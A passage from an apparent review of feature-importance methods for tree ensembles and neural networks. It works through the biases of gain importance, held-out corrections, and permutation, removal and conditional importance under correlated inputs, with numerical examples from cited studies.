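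Boosted trees with only one split each are an exception, because each tree depends on a single input. An analyst can add up all the trees that use age and draw the result as one curve. Thirteen such plots, with bar charts for the categorical inputs, would completely describe a model of the heart data. Deeper trees let the effect of age depend on other inputs, so separate plots are no longer enough.

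Restricting trees to one split lowers accuracy when inputs interact, but deeper trees can also do better because of the scale on which the model predicts. Suppose smoking doubles a patient's risk and high blood pressure triples it. The relative risks of the four groups are then 1, 2, 3 and 6, which cannot be written as the sum of one effect for smoking and one for blood pressure. The logarithms of these risks can, so trees with one split are enough if the model predicts the logarithm of the risk. Some of the depth that makes boosted models unreadable may therefore come from the choice of scale.

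Gain importance doesn't restore the lost readability, because it leaves out most of what the model does. If the target in the four-point table were y = 10a − 4b, the gains would again be 100 for a and 16 for b. The importance lists would be identical, even though b raises the prediction in one model and lowers it in the other. Protopapas and colleagues name this as the main gap in importance scores, which don't show whether an effect is positive, negative or curved, or whether it depends on other inputs. A tax inspector also can't learn from the list why the model flagged a particular invoice.

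According to Zhou, importance does show whether the model relies on a variable. That is still more than a network provides as a by-product of training, and it may be enough for choosing samples or shortening a list of proteins. But different measures of importance can give different answers for the same trees. *Identifying Systemic Lupus Erythematosus From Serum Proteomic Profiles Using Machine Learning* ranked blood proteins by three measures, all computed from a LightGBM model. Galectin-9 ranked first by gain, while SCARB2 ranked first by both SHAP and the number of splits. The full rankings by gain and SHAP were similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but only half of their top 20 proteins were the same.

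## The view that gain importance is unreliable

When two measures rank the same proteins differently, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. Critics of gain importance have therefore built test cases where they know the right answer in advance. They object that gain favors inputs with many possible split points, that an input's gain can fall when the model relies on it more, and that the way gain divides credit between correlated inputs depends partly on chance during training.

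### Inputs with many possible split points

A tree can divide the rows only one way on a yes-or-no input, but seven ways on an input with four unordered categories and 524,287 ways on one with 20. A continuous measurement offers nearly as many cut points as there are rows. The tree keeps whichever split does best on the training rows, so an input with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares this to running many statistical tests at once.

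They demonstrated the effect with random forests on simulated tables of 120 rows. The target was yes or no, one input was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. At first no input was related to the target, yet over 1,000 runs Gini importance was clearly higher for the continuous input and those with many categories. Then they made the two-category input shift the chance of a "yes" from 30% to 70%, and Gini importance still failed to pick it out. The bias also made predictions worse. The standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases, while a forest whose trees choose inputs without this bias misclassified 34%. The lowest possible error rate was 30%.

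Zhang and colleagues trace the same bias in boosted trees, starting from the fact that, without penalties, measured split gain is never negative. A split lets the model fit a separate value on each side, and two values always fit the training rows at least as well as one. The gain is zero only if the best value is the same for both sides, which almost never happens by chance.

For squared error, the gain formula from earlier shows how large this spurious gain is:

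split gain = (n_L · n_R / n) × (difference between the children's average leftovers)²

Suppose the leftovers are pure noise with variance σ². The average of the n_L leftovers on the left has variance σ²/n_L, and the average on the right has variance σ²/n_R. The expected squared difference between the two averages is the sum of these, which equals σ² · n / (n_L · n_R). The fractions cancel:

expected gain of a split on noise = σ²

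Noise alone reduces the sum of squared errors by σ² on average, wherever the cut lies and however many rows the node has. This corresponds to σ²/2n on the per-row scale that Zhang and colleagues use. The gain from a real effect grows with the number of rows. If two halves of a node truly differ by 0.1 and σ² is 1, that difference adds 2.5 to the gain in a node of 1,000 rows but only 0.05 in a node of 20, while noise adds 1 in both. Deep in a tree, where nodes are small, noise can easily outweigh a weak effect.

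This calculation assumes a cut chosen at random, but the tree chooses the best one. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single cut gains more than 4σ² about 5% of the time. With ten independent cuts, at least one does so 37% of the time. The cuts on one continuous input overlap, so they are not independent, and choosing the best one inflates the gain less than their number suggests.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with the target y = 0.1·x₁ + noise, where x₁ is a yes-or-no input and the noise has variance 1. They add two irrelevant inputs, one with six categories and one continuous. Across 1,000 repetitions, gain importance ranked both irrelevant inputs above x₁. This case is extreme because x₁ explains only about 0.25% of the variance of y, which any method would struggle to detect. But Zhou and Hooker (2019) found in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based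 Methods* that inputs with much stronger effects can also rank below irrelevant ones. In their random forests, trained on 1,000 rows, a yes-or-no input did not reliably rank above four irrelevant inputs until its effect exceeded 0.6 on the same scale, where it explained about 8% of the variance.

The bias also appears in widely used boosting software. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, simulated 6,000 rows with one continuous input and four categorical ones with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When only the ten-category input affected the target, it received 42% of the gain in LightGBM and 37% in a plain version of Friedman's algorithm. CatBoost's built-in score, which is not split gain, gave it 91%.

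They then used a dataset of 32,769 records from Amazon, where the task is to predict whether an employee should get access to a resource. The column that identifies the resource has 7,518 different values. It received a large share of the importance in all the standard libraries they tested, yet LightGBM predicted better without it.

### Estimating gain on held-out rows

Recomputing each split's gain on rows not used in training, while keeping the trained trees, overcorrects for the upward bias in gain. The leaf values still contain noise from the training rows, and on new rows that noise only adds error. With as many new rows as training rows, the expected gain of a split on an irrelevant input becomes −σ² instead of +σ².

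Zhang and colleagues instead combine the two sets of rows. In the ordinary formula, each node's score is G²/H, which is the same as G × (G/H). They take the first factor from the training rows and the second from held-out rows:

node score = G (training) × G (held-out) / H (held-out)

Squaring a noisy number raises the result on average, which is one source of the bias. Multiplying two numbers with independent noise avoids this because the errors are as likely to lower the product as to raise it, so the expected gain of a split on an irrelevant input is exactly zero. For the expected gain to be zero, the held-out factor must come from the same number of rows in the parent and in both children, so the method draws random samples of equal size from each. In the example with x₁, the corrected scores ranked x₁ first and averaged zero for the other two inputs.

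The correction can be computed after training, without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues also built it into training, in a method called UnbiasedGBM. The method divides the training rows into three parts, using one to find the best cut on each input, another to choose among the inputs and the third to decide whether the split is worth making. On 60 classification datasets, UnbiasedGBM had an average rank of 1.72 for accuracy, against 2.43 for CatBoost, 2.85 for LightGBM and 3.00 for XGBoost.

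Zhang and colleagues used the 60 datasets to test predictions, but they tested importance scores on only the 14 datasets with more than 30 inputs. They kept the top 10%, 20% or 30% of inputs according to each measure, retrained a model on them and compared accuracy. Corrected gain did best, with an average rank of 1.43, compared with 2.71 for both ordinary gain and shuffling and 3.14 for SHAP. Ordinary gain therefore did no worse than shuffling and SHAP, which its critics usually recommend instead.

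The bias matters only when some inputs offer more ways to split the rows than others. Zhou and Hooker write that it may not be a concern when all the inputs are of a similar kind. This objection hardly applies to the medical studies that ranked blood proteins by gain, because they compared continuous measurements with each other.

### Gain that falls when an input matters more

Gain can also be misleading when there is no noise. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the patients, and every patient's true score equals the prediction.

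| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Model B is the same as Model A except that cough adds 10 points, so Model B relies on cough more.

In Model A the average score is 20, and predicting 20 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,200. Fever and cough are equally good as a first split, and the tree happens to start with fever. Patients without fever average 0 and those with fever average 40, so this split lowers the error by 400. The tree then splits the patients with fever by cough, separating scores of 0 from scores of 80, and the error falls by the remaining 800. Cough gets twice as much gain as fever, although the two play identical roles in the model.

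In Model B the average is 25 and the error starts at 1,425. Cough is now the better first split. The average is 0 for patients without a cough and 50 for patients with one, for a gain of 625. Splitting the coughing patients on fever then separates scores of 10 from scores of 90, for a gain of 800.

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in Model A | 400 | 800 |
| Gain in Model B | 800 | 625 |

Cough's gain has fallen from 800 to 625, and its share of the total from 67% to 44%, although the only change was to make cough matter more. Cough now ranks below fever.

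The order of the splits explains the drop. A high score requires both symptoms, so the first split captures only part of the pattern and the second has the larger gain. Cough's larger effect in Model B moved it to the first split, which lowered its gain. If the tree had still started with fever, the gains would have been 400 for fever and 1,025 for cough.

Lundberg and colleagues call a measure consistent if changing a model so that an input has a larger effect never lowers that input's score. Neither gain nor the number of splits is consistent. They propose TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for trees. SHAP values are consistent because they average over the orders in which the inputs could enter.

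Boosting does not remove the inconsistency. As in the four-point example, later trees repeat the same splits on smaller residuals, so each feature's share of the gain stays the same. Breaking ties at random would even out the shares of fever and cough in Model A, but the trees in Model B would still always split on cough first.

However, both gains in Model B describe the tree accurately. Splitting on cough lowers the error by 625, and then splitting on fever lowers it by another 800. The mistake is to use these two numbers to compare how much the model depends on each symptom. This problem arises only when inputs interact or are correlated. In the four-point table with y = 10a + 4b, the total gains are 100 for a and 16 for b, whichever input comes first. The more a model's predictions depend on combinations of inputs, the less reliable its gains are for close comparisons.

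### Correlated inputs

Suppose the four-point table had an extra column that was an exact copy of a. Every split on a would be equally good on the copy. If the software breaks ties by column order, a gets a gain of 100 and the copy gets zero. If it restricts each split to a random subset of columns, the two share the 100. With seven identical columns sharing the 100 equally, each would get about 14, and b, with 16, would rank first. The model's predictions would be the same in all these cases.

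Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are close. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that boosting amplifies small differences between such inputs. Once a tree splits on one of two correlated inputs, the remaining errors change in a way that favors the same input in later trees.

They illustrate this with a simplified version of boosting that adds a fraction η of a straight-line fit at each step. Let A and B have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the target be A plus noise. After a first step on A, the leftover is (1 − η)·A plus noise, and the gains available at the second step are

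gain from A = (1 − η)²

gain from B = ρ² · (1 − η)²

With ρ = 0.9, A's gain is 1.23 times B's, so the second step uses A again. But A is the source of the signal here, so its higher gain is justified. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this simplified procedure would alternate between the two inputs if the target depended equally on both. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to cut points, deeper trees and random column sampling, and the evidence for this is experimental.

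In their simulations, 50 inputs formed ten groups of five, and the inputs in a group contributed equally to the target. The share of a group's importance held by its top input grew steadily with the number of trees. They measured stability by repeating the procedure 50 times and correlating the rankings. When inputs within a group had a correlation of 0.9, the usual practice of choosing the best of 30 tuned models had a stability of 0.958, and a single model with about 15,000 trees had 0.938. Averaging the scores of 30 models trained with different random seeds gave a higher stability of 0.977.

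The model with 15,000 trees is weak evidence for their mechanism because its predictions were clearly worse than those of the other models and its rankings were already the least stable when the inputs were uncorrelated. The effect is much larger on a breast cancer dataset in which 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9. Stability there was 0.376 for single models and 0.925 with averaging. However, when one input caused the target and another was only correlated with it at 0.9, averaging over deliberately varied models raised the second input's share from 6.8% to 8.9%.

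These measurements are all of SHAP values, so switching from gain to SHAP does not solve the problem. If a model splits on one of two near-duplicate inputs, any faithful description of that model will credit the one it used. *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026), an astronomical study, found similar instability in XGBoost's scores. The scores of secondary inputs differed significantly between runs because random sampling of rows changed the early trees, even though every split could choose from all inputs. Leaving out an important input can also inflate the scores of inputs correlated with it. The paper gives the example of omitting black hole mass, the dominant predictor of when central galaxies stop forming stars.

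Correlation can push irrelevant inputs to the top of the importance ranking. In a random forest simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), the relevant inputs ranked first when all inputs were independent or equally correlated. When the correlations were uneven, the irrelevant inputs ranked first on average over 1,000 runs. This may be partly because forests often consider only some of the inputs at each split, so an input correlated with a relevant one can be chosen when the relevant one is unavailable. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues also found that tree building prefers correlated inputs.

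In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that no feature ranking, whether based on gain or another score, can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear (very strongly correlated). Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a collinear pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. A stable ranking must therefore be unfaithful to one of the models or leave the pair unordered.

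Analysts can instead score the pair as a unit. Because gain is additive, the gains of a and its copy sum to 100 however the trees divide it. *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach* (2025), a study of insider trading, uses a related method. It treats XGBoost's built-in ranking as unreliable, so it also clusters the correlated inputs and produces a second ranking by shuffling.

### A test with known answers

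In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) tested XGBoost's scores on simulated data with six inputs. A yes-or-no input accounted for 80% of the true importance, two others for 10% each, and three continuous inputs had no effect. They trained on up to 5,000 rows with two levels of noise and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. The table gives the average scores at 5,000 rows.

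| | True share | XGBoost, less noise | XGBoost, more noise | SHAP, less noise | SHAP, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no input | 80% | 91.9% | 80.7% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| First weaker input | 10% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Second weaker input | 10% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 13.6% | 11.5% |
| Three irrelevant inputs together | 0% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 31.9% |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost fails to separate relevant from irrelevant inputs, with or without SHAP. The scores support this for the noisier data, where the irrelevant inputs scored between 2.7% and 3.6% each and the weaker relevant ones 4.4% and 5.2%. Gaps this small could easily reverse in a single run. Yet on average XGBoost ranked every relevant input above every irrelevant one at both noise levels, and it always ranked the strongest first. Its own scores for the irrelevant inputs were also much lower than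 SHAP's.

The paper does not specify which XGBoost score it used. The figures look more like average gain per split than total gain, because the yes-or-no input gets more than its true share and the weaker inputs get far less than theirs. A boosted model may split on the weaker inputs hundreds of times for small gains, which lowers their average gain. If the scores are average gains, the understated shares of the weaker inputs are little evidence about total gain.

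Single trees did best in the test, especially Optimal Trees, a method that chooses all of a tree's splits together instead of one at a time. Both kinds of single tree recovered the true shares to within about one percentage point. But the data came from a single tree with three splits, which suits these methods. Dunn, who works at the company Interpretable AI, is also one of the inventors of Optimal Trees. In another experiment, only three of the seven inputs mattered, and the share that XGBoost gave to the other four fell toward zero as the training set grew to 5,000 rows.

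### Other corrections and what the libraries use

Several other methods use rows that a tree did not train on. Zhou and Hooker do this for random forests, where each tree's random resample leaves out about a third of the rows, which can serve as a test set. Irrelevant inputs then score zero on average. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proof of this relies on squared error and does not carry over to boosted trees, which often use other losses.

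Adler and Painsky change the training instead. At each node, they divide the rows into five parts, find the best cut for each input on four parts and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for every part, then split on the input that did best on the tested rows. In their simulation, the only relevant input received 99.5% of the gain. But with identical settings, the method had a higher error than LightGBM on six of ten real datasets, by up to 16%.

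Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, starts from another way to write total gain. Each split on an input changes the predictions of the rows that pass through it. Multiplying each row's change by its leftover and adding up the products gives the total gain of that input. In the four-point table, the leftovers are −7, −3, 3 and 7. The splits on a change the predictions by −5, −5, 5 and 5, and those on b by −2, 2, −2 and 2:

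a: 35 + 15 + 15 + 35 = 100

b: 14 − 6 − 6 + 14 = 16

Sun's method, TreeInner, computes the same sum on held-out rows. Irrelevant inputs then tend to score below zero, probably because later trees repeat some of the mistakes of earlier ones. Sun considers this an advantage because it separates irrelevant inputs more clearly from relevant ones. Sun also questions whether zero is the right score for a useless input. TreeInner identified the relevant inputs best in three of four simulated tasks, and the results of the fourth were too uncertain to tell. Sun also shows that, if the irrelevant inputs are independent of the others, the bias of ordinary total gain approaches zero as the number of training rows grows.

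MDI+, a method for random forests, treats a tree as a linear regression. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (Tang, Levina and Zhu, 2025) describes the equivalence. Each split becomes a column that is positive for rows sent left, negative for rows sent right and zero for rows that never reach the split, and regressing the target on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. A split's gain is the variation in the target that its column explains. MDI+ replaces the plain regression with one that penalizes large coefficients and evaluates the result on rows left out of the fit.

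Few of these corrections have reached the software that most people use. The R package ranger offers one for random forests, from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018). It takes almost no more time to compute than the standard score, and builds on the idea of adding irrelevant columns that resemble the real ones, measuring their importance and subtracting it from that of the real columns. XGBoost and LightGBM have adopted TreeSHAP but, like scikit-learn, still compute gain on training rows.

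### When gain can be trusted

Gain is most reliable for finding a few dominant inputs in a large table. Suppose an input explains 1% of the target's variance. In the heart data, with 270 patients, its first split would gain about 2.7σ², and a lucky split on noise could easily match that. With 100,000 rows, it would gain about 1,000σ². Trees added after the model has learned the real patterns contribute only gain from noise, so stopping training when the error on new rows stops falling protects the importance scores as well as the predictions.

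Small differences between scores mean much less, especially among the weaker inputs. Retraining with several random seeds shows which positions in the ranking are stable. Adding a shuffled copy of each column and retraining shows how much gain an irrelevant input of the same kind would receive. An input that scores no higher than its shuffled copy has no evidence in its favor. Neither check detects the fever and cough problem, which can be stable across seeds and involves no noise. An analyst who suspects strong interactions needs a measure that does not depend on the order of the splits.

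Gain is least reliable for tables that mix yes-or-no flags with codes that can take many values. The tax audit model described earlier uses such a table. Its flag for whether a booking falls on the last day of a quarter has one possible split, while supplier countries and journal codes can take dozens of values. A high rank for the flag would be fairly strong evidence that it matters, but a high rank for the journal code could be partly due to its many categories.

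## Measuring any model by shuffling or removing inputs

Much of the trouble with gain comes from how the software builds trees, such as the order of the splits and the number of cuts each input allows. A measure that uses only a finished model's predictions avoids this and works for neural networks as well as trees. The analyst shuffles or removes one input and records how much worse the predictions become. People who favor this approach see no need for a special measure for networks. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) uses such a test alongside an analysis of gradients because the test is an "external, performance-based measure" that does not depend on a model's weights.

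### Three ways to take an input away

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it applies to any model. The analyst shuffles the values of one input among the rows, leaves everything else in place and runs the trained model again:

permutation importance of x = loss with x shuffled − loss with the original data

Scoring inputs by shuffling them in new rows avoids gain's bias toward inputs with many possible splits. If an input has no connection to the target or to the other inputs, shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of the rows, so its expected score is zero however many categories it has. This doesn't hold on training rows, because the model may have used the input to memorize noise.

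The second method, leave one covariate out ("covariate" is another word for input), trains a new model without the input:

removal importance of x = loss of a model trained without x − loss of the full model

Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008 for random forests, keeps the trained model but replaces x only with values that are plausible given the rest of the row:

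conditional importance of x = loss with x redrawn given the other inputs − loss with the original data

An ordinary shuffle might give an 80-year-old patient the maximum heart rate of a 25-year-old. A conditional shuffle exchanges heart rates only among patients who are similar in age and other related inputs. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) let analysts adjust how related an input must be to count, so they can choose a measure between the ordinary and the fully conditional one.

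These methods need very different amounts of computation for a large network. Ordinary shuffling needs only predictions. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports that 50 shuffles of 10,000 to 17,333 rows took between 10 seconds and a minute per input on a laptop.

Removal requires training one model with every input and one more for each input removed, so a network with 1,000 genes as inputs would need 1,001 training runs. Training is also partly random, and the performance of two runs can differ by more than a weak input contributes. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *xplainfi* several refits per input, which multiplies the number of runs further.

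Several methods estimate an input's importance without fully retraining the model. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) trains the network once, sets one input to its average and solves a single regression to estimate how the weights should change. In a simulation with four inputs, this took 0.6 seconds, against 7.5 for retraining, and was just as accurate. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) starts from the full model's weights, blanks out the input and trains only briefly, which also works for boosted trees. TabPFN, a pretrained network, reads the whole training table each time it makes predictions, so *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) deletes the input's column and runs the network once more.

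Conditional permutation needs no retraining, but it needs a model of how each input depends on the others. Burk and colleagues' software offers a fast method that assumes normally distributed inputs and a slower one that also handles categorical inputs. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) reports that the random forest version works well up to about 500 rows and becomes intractable on larger tables.

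### The two examples

Suppose a network has learned the four-point table with y = 10a + 4b perfectly, so its loss is zero. Shuffling a gives each row an even chance of receiving the wrong value, and a wrong value moves the prediction by 10. The average squared error becomes ½ × 100 = 50. Shuffling b instead gives ½ × 16 = 8.

The permutation scores have the same ratio as the gains but are twice as large. Gain per row was 25 for a and 4 for b, which adds up to the 29 there was to explain, while the permutation scores add up to 58. The scores double because a model without a would predict the average over a, whereas a shuffled model uses the value of a from another row, and the difference between two random values has twice the variance of one. Removing each input and retraining gives 25 and 4, the same as gain. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli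 and colleagues, 2026) proves that this factor of two holds for any perfect model under squared error.

In the fever and cough example, the two measures disagree about the order. Model B predicts 10 points for cough alone, 90 for both symptoms and zero otherwise. Shuffling cough moves the prediction by 10 for patients without fever and by 90 for patients with it, half of the time in each case:

cough: ½ × (10² + 90²)/2 = 2,050

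Shuffling fever changes nothing for patients without a cough and moves the prediction by 80 for the others:

fever: ½ × (0² + 80²)/2 = 1,600

| Model B | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Removal with retraining | 800 | 1,025 |

In Model A, fever and cough play identical roles, and both have a permutation importance of 1,600. Making cough matter more raises its score to 2,050 and leaves fever's unchanged, as it should.

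The total of 1,425 consists of 400 for fever by itself, 625 for cough by itself and 400 that only the combination explains. Gain credited the combination's 400 entirely to fever because the tree split on fever second. Removal counts that 400 for both symptoms, since removing either one loses it. The removal scores therefore sum to 1,825, which is 400 more than the total.

### Rows that cannot exist

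Neither example has correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, studied what happens when inputs are correlated. They generated ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Since all the inputs have the same spread, the coefficients give the correct ranking, with x₁₀ first, x₉ second and x₁ to x₅ tied for third. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, then averaged the permutation rankings over repeated simulations.

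All three models ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, while the linear regression still ranked every input correctly. In a variant with other correlations and table sizes, adding rows removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

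Shuffling causes this error by creating combinations that the data do not contain. If x₁ and x₂ almost always rise and fall together, the training table has hardly any rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂, but a shuffled table has many. The model has to extrapolate on those rows, so its loss there reflects guesses. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling would produce pregnant men. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) prefers shuffling to the trees' own ranking but warns of the same problem. One of its inputs is a density computed from the size, width and length of a light pattern, so shuffling any of the four produces rows where the density no longer matches the other three.

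Shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated inputs in both forests and neural networks, but for different reasons. Hooker and Mentch trained both on data where y depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁. For a row with a high x₁ and a low x₂, some of the forest's trees average the nearest training rows where both are high, and others average rows where both are low. The forest's prediction therefore depends on x₂ in a region without data, so shuffling x₂ makes it look important. A hundred neural networks agreed where there were data and diverged elsewhere. Under squared error, random mistakes in either direction raise the loss, so the scores of correlated inputs go up.

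The four-point table shows how arbitrary the result can be. Add a column c that is an exact copy of a. The three formulas below make the same predictions for every row that can occur, because a and c are always equal:

| Permutation importance | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a + 4b | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| 5a + 5c + 4b | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 30a − 20c + 4b | 450 | 200 | 8 |

Shuffling can therefore understate an input's importance as well as overstate it. If the model spreads its reliance over two similar columns, shuffling one does less damage because the other still carries much of the same information. A penalty on large weights favors the second formula, so there is reason to expect understatement in a well-regularized network.

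### Why a later study found less of a problem

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input simulation and found the error only in the forest. Their network's scores for x₁ and x₂ stayed close to the values without correlation. The network's average squared error on new rows was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. The variance of the noise is also 0.01, so the network had learned the true function almost perfectly. That function is a weighted sum, and a model that has learned it also predicts correctly where there are no data. The networks in the two studies came from different software, which may explain why one extrapolated better. Rankings also exaggerate small errors here. Since x₁ to x₅ are tied, even a slight inflation puts x₁ and x₂ ahead of the other three, although passing x₉ takes an inflation of 44%.

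They also trained three models on 506 records of house values in Boston and compared ordinary shuffling with a restricted version. The restricted method converts each input to a normal scale, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the part it could not predict and converts the result back. They conclude that extrapolation had little effect on the network and the random forest. The same inputs were most important to the network under both methods, led by access to highways and the property tax rate.

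The sizes of the network's scores did change. Its score for highway access was about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with restricted shuffling. Restricted shuffling lowers the scores of correlated inputs even for a perfect model, so this difference does not prove that the network extrapolated badly. In the ten-input simulation, the true function's score for x₁ is 0.167 with ordinary shuffling and 0.033 with restricted shuffling, a fivefold difference without any extrapolation error.

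The third model, a linear regression with products of pairs of inputs, extrapolated very badly. Its score for the share of land zoned for large lots was about 220 with ordinary shuffling and 0.72 with restricted shuffling. The variance of the house values is only 84, so shuffling this one input made the regression much worse than predicting the average for every house. The regression was still the most accurate of the three models on the test rows, explaining 92% of the variance against 85% for the network and 80% for the forest. A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary test rows and still have unreliable permutation scores.

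Zhu and Apley's simulations suggest that the amount of data also matters. In one, they trained 100 networks, each on a separate sample of 200 rows, with two nearly identical inputs that were about equally important. The two inputs had nearly equal scores on average, but the scores varied widely between networks. In the worst case, one input scored 0.20 and the other 0.93, on a square-root scale. A permutation score describes one fitted model, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting its range over all models that predict about equally well.

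Another simulation had 10,000 rows and four inputs. x₁ and x₂ were equally important, x₃ was less important and strongly correlated with x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. All three models explained about 97% of the variance. The table gives the square roots of the permutation scores.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
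| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

Only the network's scores had the right pattern. The boosted trees' scores ranked x₂ above x₃ but by a smaller margin, and the forest's ranked x₃ above x₂. Zhu and Apley attribute the tree models' incorrect scores to extrapolation, because these models predicted much less accurately than the network on a test set with independent inputs. The boosted trees' gain importance was worse still, ranking x₃ first. Permutation importance may therefore suit networks better than trees when data is plentiful and relationships are smooth.

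### The cost of avoiding extrapolation

Removal and conditional permutation avoid impossible rows, but they give correlated inputs low scores. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and x has the weight β. Then

permutation importance of x = 2β²

removal importance of x = β² · (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the removal score is 19% of what it would be without correlation. In the table with the copied column, a and c would both score zero, because a new model trained without one can use the other. Hooker and Mentch's simulation tested four alternatives, which retrained the model, redrew the input conditionally or did both. All four lowered the scores of the correlated pair.

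Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Gao and colleagues trained a network to forecast winter rainfall in the southwestern United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, some of them nearly duplicates. Two indices for the tropical Pacific, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, looked very important when they set them to their averages in the trained network, but much less so after retraining. The network relied on these indices, but a forecaster could do without either one. Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that, like retraining, give low importance to an input that others can replace. Zhu and Apley consider this understatement of importance as serious a problem as extrapolation.

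Burk and colleagues' example shows both effects. The target was 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own. In a random forest, ordinary shuffling gave x₁ a score of 6.7 and x₂ a spurious 0.15. Conditional shuffling reduced x₂'s score to 0.004, but it also reduced x₁'s to 3.1.

Testing correlated inputs as a group avoids much of this dilemma. If an analyst shuffles a and its copy together, so that they stay equal, the pair scores 50 under all three formulas above. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (Maasland, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs to correct individual scores. The method shuffles two inputs together, retrains the model and averages the results, giving more weight to pairs with stronger correlations. In a version of the ten-input simulation with XGBoost, shuffling single inputs and retraining ranked the correlated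 pair too low, and the pairwise method restored the correct order. It failed when an important input was correlated with an irrelevant one, because it raised the irrelevant input's score and lowered the important one's.

One can also check whether shuffling has caused extrapolation before using a slower measure. Foote and Krizanc's test for random forests measures how far each shuffled row lies from the training rows that share its leaves, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers. The test weakens as the number of inputs grows, because all distances become similar, and it needs leaves, which a neural network does not have.

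Zhu and Apley's own measure also works for networks. It moves an input a short way from its real value, records the change in the prediction and adds up these changes across the input's range. For the 100 networks trained on 200 rows, its scores varied between networks, relative to their averages, a quarter to a half as much as the permutation scores did. However, it doesn't use the targets, so it measures how much an input changes the predictions but not whether the input improves them.

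### Which properties of gain survive

| Property of gain | Shuffling | Removal with retraining | Conditional shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free after training | No, extra predictions | No, a new model per input | No, a model of the inputs |
| In units of loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sums to the total | No | No | No |
| One score per named input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second property improves, since all three measures can use the loss on new rows. The main drawback is the lack of completeness. Halving the permutation scores makes them add up to the total in the four-point table, but for fever and cough the halved scores exceed the total because both symptoms receive credit for the combination. Correlation can instead make the removal scores too low, and a column and its copy can both score zero.

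Zhu and Apley argue that completeness is undesirable when inputs are correlated. If two inputs have equal positive weights and one nearly always rises when the other falls, their sum hardly varies. Scores that had to add up to that small variance would be close to zero for both inputs, although changing either one alone would change the prediction a great deal.

Without completeness, an analyst also can't add up the scores of several columns, as they could with gain. To score chest pain in the heart-disease network, the analyst has to shuffle all the chest-pain columns together, because shuffling them one at a time would create patients with two types of chest pain or none.

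## Dividing accuracy among the inputs with Shapley values

Gain and removal both fail to divide the accuracy that comes only from knowing fever and cough together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff that players in a game earn together. The rule requires only the payoff that each group of players can earn. An analyst can get the equivalent numbers for groups of inputs from any model's predictions, so the rule's supporters regard it as a common scale for trees and networks.

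### The rule and its use for single predictions
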